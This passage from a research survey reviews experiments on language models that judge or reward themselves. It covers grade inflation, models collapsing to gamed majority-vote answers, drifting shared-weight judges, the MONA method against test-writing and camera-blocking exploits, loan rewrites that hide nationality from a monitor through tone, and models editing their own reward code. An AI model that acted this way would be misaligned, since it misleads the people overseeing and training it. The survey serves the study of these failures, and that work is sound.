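A model that grades itself meets these conditions if its grade is its reward, because it can always give itself a grade of 1. Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each task had an outside score, which for the summaries measured word overlap with a reference summary. In the control arm, the model only did the task, and the outside score set its reward. In the "honest" arm, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" arm, the model's own grade was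 its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade arm climbed to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05, compared with an outside score of about 0.20 in the control arm. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. Inflation in the selfgrade arm was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest arm, it was still about 0.55 for summaries, but near zero or negative for the other two tasks. Control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. Part of the remaining 0.55 may come from a difference in scale, because a good summary can use different words from the reference, so a fair grade could be well above its overlap score.

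Inflation didn't always replace the task. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades.

A stop-gradient would have changed nothing in the selfgrade arm, where the model raised its reward by writing a higher number, much as the gridworld agent raises its reward by stepping on a tile. Ignoring the grade removed the incentive to inflate it. This separates the grade from the reward more crudely than decoupled approval, which still uses a rating to set the reward.

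Africa and Ting warn that ignoring the grade may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it or which data they use for later training. The models here were small, and they could tamper only by writing a higher number. Selecting the honest-arm model that gave itself the best grades would also bring back the incentive to inflate them, as other outer loops do.

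### Judges that change and judges that stay fixed

Four experiments compare a judge that changes during training with one that stays fixed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for maths answers that agreed with the majority of its own attempts. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used the model's *self-certainty* as the reward, which measures how far its next-word predictions are from an even spread over the vocabulary. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) let image generators judge whether their own pictures matched the prompt. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model check its own answers against a list of requirements.

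| Source of the reward | Judge changes with the model | Judge or labels stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on maths answers | accuracy rises, then collapses | stable, with similar accuracy |
| Self-certainty | stable | the model soon exploits the judge |
| Match between image and prompt | GenEval falls by 9.4 points | GenEval falls by 7.6 points |
| Checklist of requirements | IFEval falls from 73.9% to 55.1% | IFEval stays at 73.8% |

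GenEval tests whether generated images contain what the prompt describes, and IFEval tests whether a language model follows instructions that a program can check.

Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On a set of difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earned the maximum reward because the sampled answers to each problem always matched one another.

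Training stayed stable when the votes were collected only once, from the original model, and the winning answers were stored. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 stored answers are "1". A model that always answers "1" would earn a reward of 1 on every problem if the vote were retaken as the model changed, but an average of only 0.02 from the stored answers. Storing the answers doesn't correct them. If 18 of the original 32 attempts agree on a wrong answer, that answer remains the label throughout training.

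Collapse also seems to need a steady supply of new problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only 30 problems from one competition, it soon settled on a single answer to each. Every attempt at a problem then earned the same reward, so none did better than average and the updates stopped. They think this is why accuracy held up. On a large problem set, new disagreements keep arising, and the model can eliminate them all by giving the same answer to every problem. Training on only the easiest third of the difficult problems delayed the collapse. Setting aside 1% of the problems, with known answers, was enough to tell when to stop training.

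It is less clear how much of the model's ability a collapse destroys. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on majority votes did about as well on other tasks after a collapse as before it. The paper suggests that the models had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while most of the reasoning before it stayed intact. Shafayat and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost random text.

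The result for self-certainty was the opposite. When a fixed copy of the original model supplied the certainty scores, the policy quickly learned to exploit it, while scores from the changing policy kept training stable. Later experiments cast doubt on that stability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps, even in the one setting where majority voting stayed stable. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that the certainty of two small models kept rising while their accuracy on maths problems fell to zero. Stable training in one run therefore doesn't show that a judge that changes with the model is safe. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

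Freezing probably worked for votes because a stored answer matches only one result per problem, however the policy words its response. It probably failed for certainty because a frozen network scores any text, so the policy can search for text that the network scores too highly.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that, with a frozen critic as the reward, the form of the critic's score determined whether performance declined late in training. Every version that used the continuous score declined, as the policy exploited the score's remaining length bias. With the uncalibrated score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. With a different form of the score, length stayed within 13% of its starting value, and accuracy showed no late collapse over 300 steps.

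Better judges are harder to exploit, or at least the exploitation is harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against ordinary judges got nearly perfect rewards through severe reward hacking. Policies trained against judges that reason before they decide also got nearly perfect rewards, but their scores from a larger, trusted judge rose too. Those scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Since the trusted judge was also a language model, the sudden rise could mean that the policies had learned to give better answers or to exploit language-model judges in general.

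### Shared weights behind a stop-gradient

Chen and Pan's experiment comes closest to the leak through a shared encoder. Their main image generator, Scale-RAE, contains a language model that can also look at an image in compressed form and answer whether it fits the prompt. The strength of its "Yes" is the reward. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

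advantage = sg((reward − average reward) / spread of rewards)

The stop-gradient keeps gradients from flowing through the judge. Chen and Pan trained the same parts of the generator in two ways. In the frozen arm, the judge used only the original weights, while in the shared arm it also used the adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusted to improve the images. Every update to the generator in the shared arm therefore changed the judge as a side effect.

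To test whether the judge itself got worse, they prepared pairs of good and bad images before training and had the judge score them again at every checkpoint. This is the same kind of test as comparing a reward network's outputs on fixed probe inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, the frozen judge stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge fell to 0.630 even though the stop-gradient was in place throughout training.

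However, most of the damage occurred even when the judge was frozen. GenEval fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked coherent and varied, but they drifted from their prompts. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. When the reward instead measured how well the generator could remove noise from its own images, GenEval hardly changed with either judge. Self-judging alone therefore isn't enough to cause the failure, which also depends on what the judge measures.

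A frozen judge also goes out of date as the generator changes. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Every 2,000 steps, Chen and Pan tried updating the judge on its own labels for the generator's latest images, then freezing it again. Each update helped briefly, but the best correlation in each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. The judge's new labels contained no independent evidence about its mistakes.

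Their remedy lets the judge change for the first 250 steps, then locks it and sends a few images to the outside judges. Another copy of the judge keeps changing. When it scores an image much higher than the locked copy does, the shared weights have probably drifted in a way that raises that image's score, so the outside judges check it. The full method also scores each image at several levels of added noise, which makes it harder to get a high score with one lucky final image.

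| Reward for Scale-RAE | Share of images judged from outside | GenEval | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.495 | – |
| Locked judge alone | none | 0.449 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge with outside checks | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | 2.64 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 0.602 | 2.91 |
| Three outside judges alone | all | 0.515 | 7.43 |
| One outside judge of prompt fit alone | all | 0.560 | 10.38 |

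Locking the judge without outside checks left the generator worse than before training. When outside judges checked 1 image in 16, the generator improved, with little overhead. More outside judging was not always better. When the three outside judges scored every image, the scores they gave rose a great deal, but the GenEval score rose only slightly. Chen and Pan found the same failure in a second, stronger image generator, and the remedies ranked in the same order.

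Dash and colleagues studied language models trained with a reward that gives partial credit. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. When the same network writes and judges the answers, a training step can raise this reward by improving the answers or by making the judge output "yes" more often. Without intervention, the network's IFEval score fell by almost 19 points in 400 steps.

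With the untrained starting model as a fixed judge, the score was 73.83% after 200 steps, compared with 73.89% at the start. Freezing the judge prevented the collapse, but the model did not improve. With the same checklists, the score rose to 82.41% when the judge was a separate model with 20 billion parameters, and to 84.00% when it was one with 120 billion. The score with a frozen judge thus depended heavily on how good the judge was.

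They also found a way to keep one network in both roles. They kept training it as a judge on labeled examples and its own recent answers, and penalized it for saying "yes" to any item when the answer had failed the checklist overall. After 100 steps it reached 77.02%, a gain of about 3 points, though the comparison with the collapsed run is loose because that run lasted four times as long. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes related safeguards for majority voting, including a slowly updated teacher and a detector for correct answers that are disappearing from the vote, but notes that these rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

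### Stopping credit from later steps

A model can still earn credit for influencing a separate judge. *MONA* removes the part of that credit that comes from later steps by training each step only on its own reward and approval. A stop-gradient keeps credit from reaching certain parameters, while *MONA* keeps it from passing back to earlier steps, where trial-and-error learning would otherwise use it.

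In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, helps to produce its own reward. It writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code that earns up to 1 point depending on how many of those tests it passes. Another language model rates the tests for correctness, and this rating counts toward the reward with a weight of 0.1, but it doesn't check how thoroughly the tests cover the problem. If a thorough set and an easy set are both correct, and the model's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and 100% of the easy ones, the model earns more reward by writing the easy set.

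| Tests written | Credit to the test-writing step in ordinary training | Credit in *MONA* |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The *MONA* model earned less reward and wrote better code. As the example shows, *MONA* only removes the incentive to write easy tests and doesn't add one to write thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it tried during training.

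The model can still cheat within a single step. After writing its tests, it can write code that recognises each one and returns the expected answer. *MONA* rewards this just as ordinary training does.

The sensor-tampering test takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the bottom row, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both. The second box always increases the total reward, because it would take 100 extra steps to cancel the gain and an episode lasts at most 50.

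The researchers varied how many future steps of reward the agent counted. With perfect approval, an agent that counted only the present step pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. Results were similar with a neural network. Ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera in two of three runs, while *MONA* produced the intended behaviour. When the researchers started *MONA* from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick. *MONA* therefore works at least partly by changing what training reinforces, not only by keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

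The approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the overseer knew the right answer in advance. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. At some horizon, agents still performed well without tampering, but finding that horizon in practice would require knowing how many steps the tampering takes. In a variant where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe.

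Freezing is used again in a third test, where it fails. A model rewrites loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. *MONA* didn't, as long as the approval came from a judgement of the rewritten text. When the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval, the hidden signal returned. The frozen model's decisions depended on the tone of the text, so hiding nationality in the tone earned approval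 immediately.

The main drawback of *MONA* is that it loses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The paper's example is "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a blunder when they saw it and understood its brilliance only after the game. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each state, *MONA* is guaranteed to do at least as well as that expert, but ordinary training usually earns more reward. The experiments provide little evidence of how large the loss would be on useful work, because in all three tests the extra reward from ordinary training came from the behaviour that the researchers wanted to prevent.

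### Models that edited their reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues reported the best-known early case of a language model altering its own reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them access to the code that computed their reward. The models had never been trained to rewrite that code, but they still did so, in fewer than 1% of trials. Retraining them not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

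In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues review 19 studies, including Denison and colleagues' experiment. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measures what it sets out to measure, covers the whole behaviour and applies outside the laboratory. Denison and colleagues' experiment was rated "proceed with caution" on all three. The review calls the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a rating of its quality, not an estimate of probability. Its main reservations about this experiment are the low rate of tampering and the artificial series of training tasks. Uuk and colleagues take the low rate to mean that models rarely progress to tampering by themselves, not that they are unable to tamper. They consider it unknown whether models would tamper without such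 preparation.

The self-judging models began to game their rewards during ordinary training on maths problems, instructions and image prompts, without a special series of tasks. But gaming the reward was a much smaller step for them, since a model that writes its own grade doesn't have to find and edit any code. The review's searches ended in August 2025, and neither of the two reward-hacking studies it covers concerns a model that judges itself. The review also predates the measurements of reward-seeking in o3 and the text gridworlds in which models seemed to exploit a false observation.

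A tampering rate below 1% is more reassuring in a model that has finished training than in one that is still learning. Take the simple update rule used earlier for traits, with a step size of 0.1, and suppose that tampering earns 1 point more than honest work. A model that tampers in 0.1% of its attempts would, on average, tamper in half of them after a little over 70 steps. In practice, training can reinforce only the attempts it samples. At a rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten batches of 100 attempts contain no tampering, so a short run might never sample it, while a long run with large batches almost certainly would.
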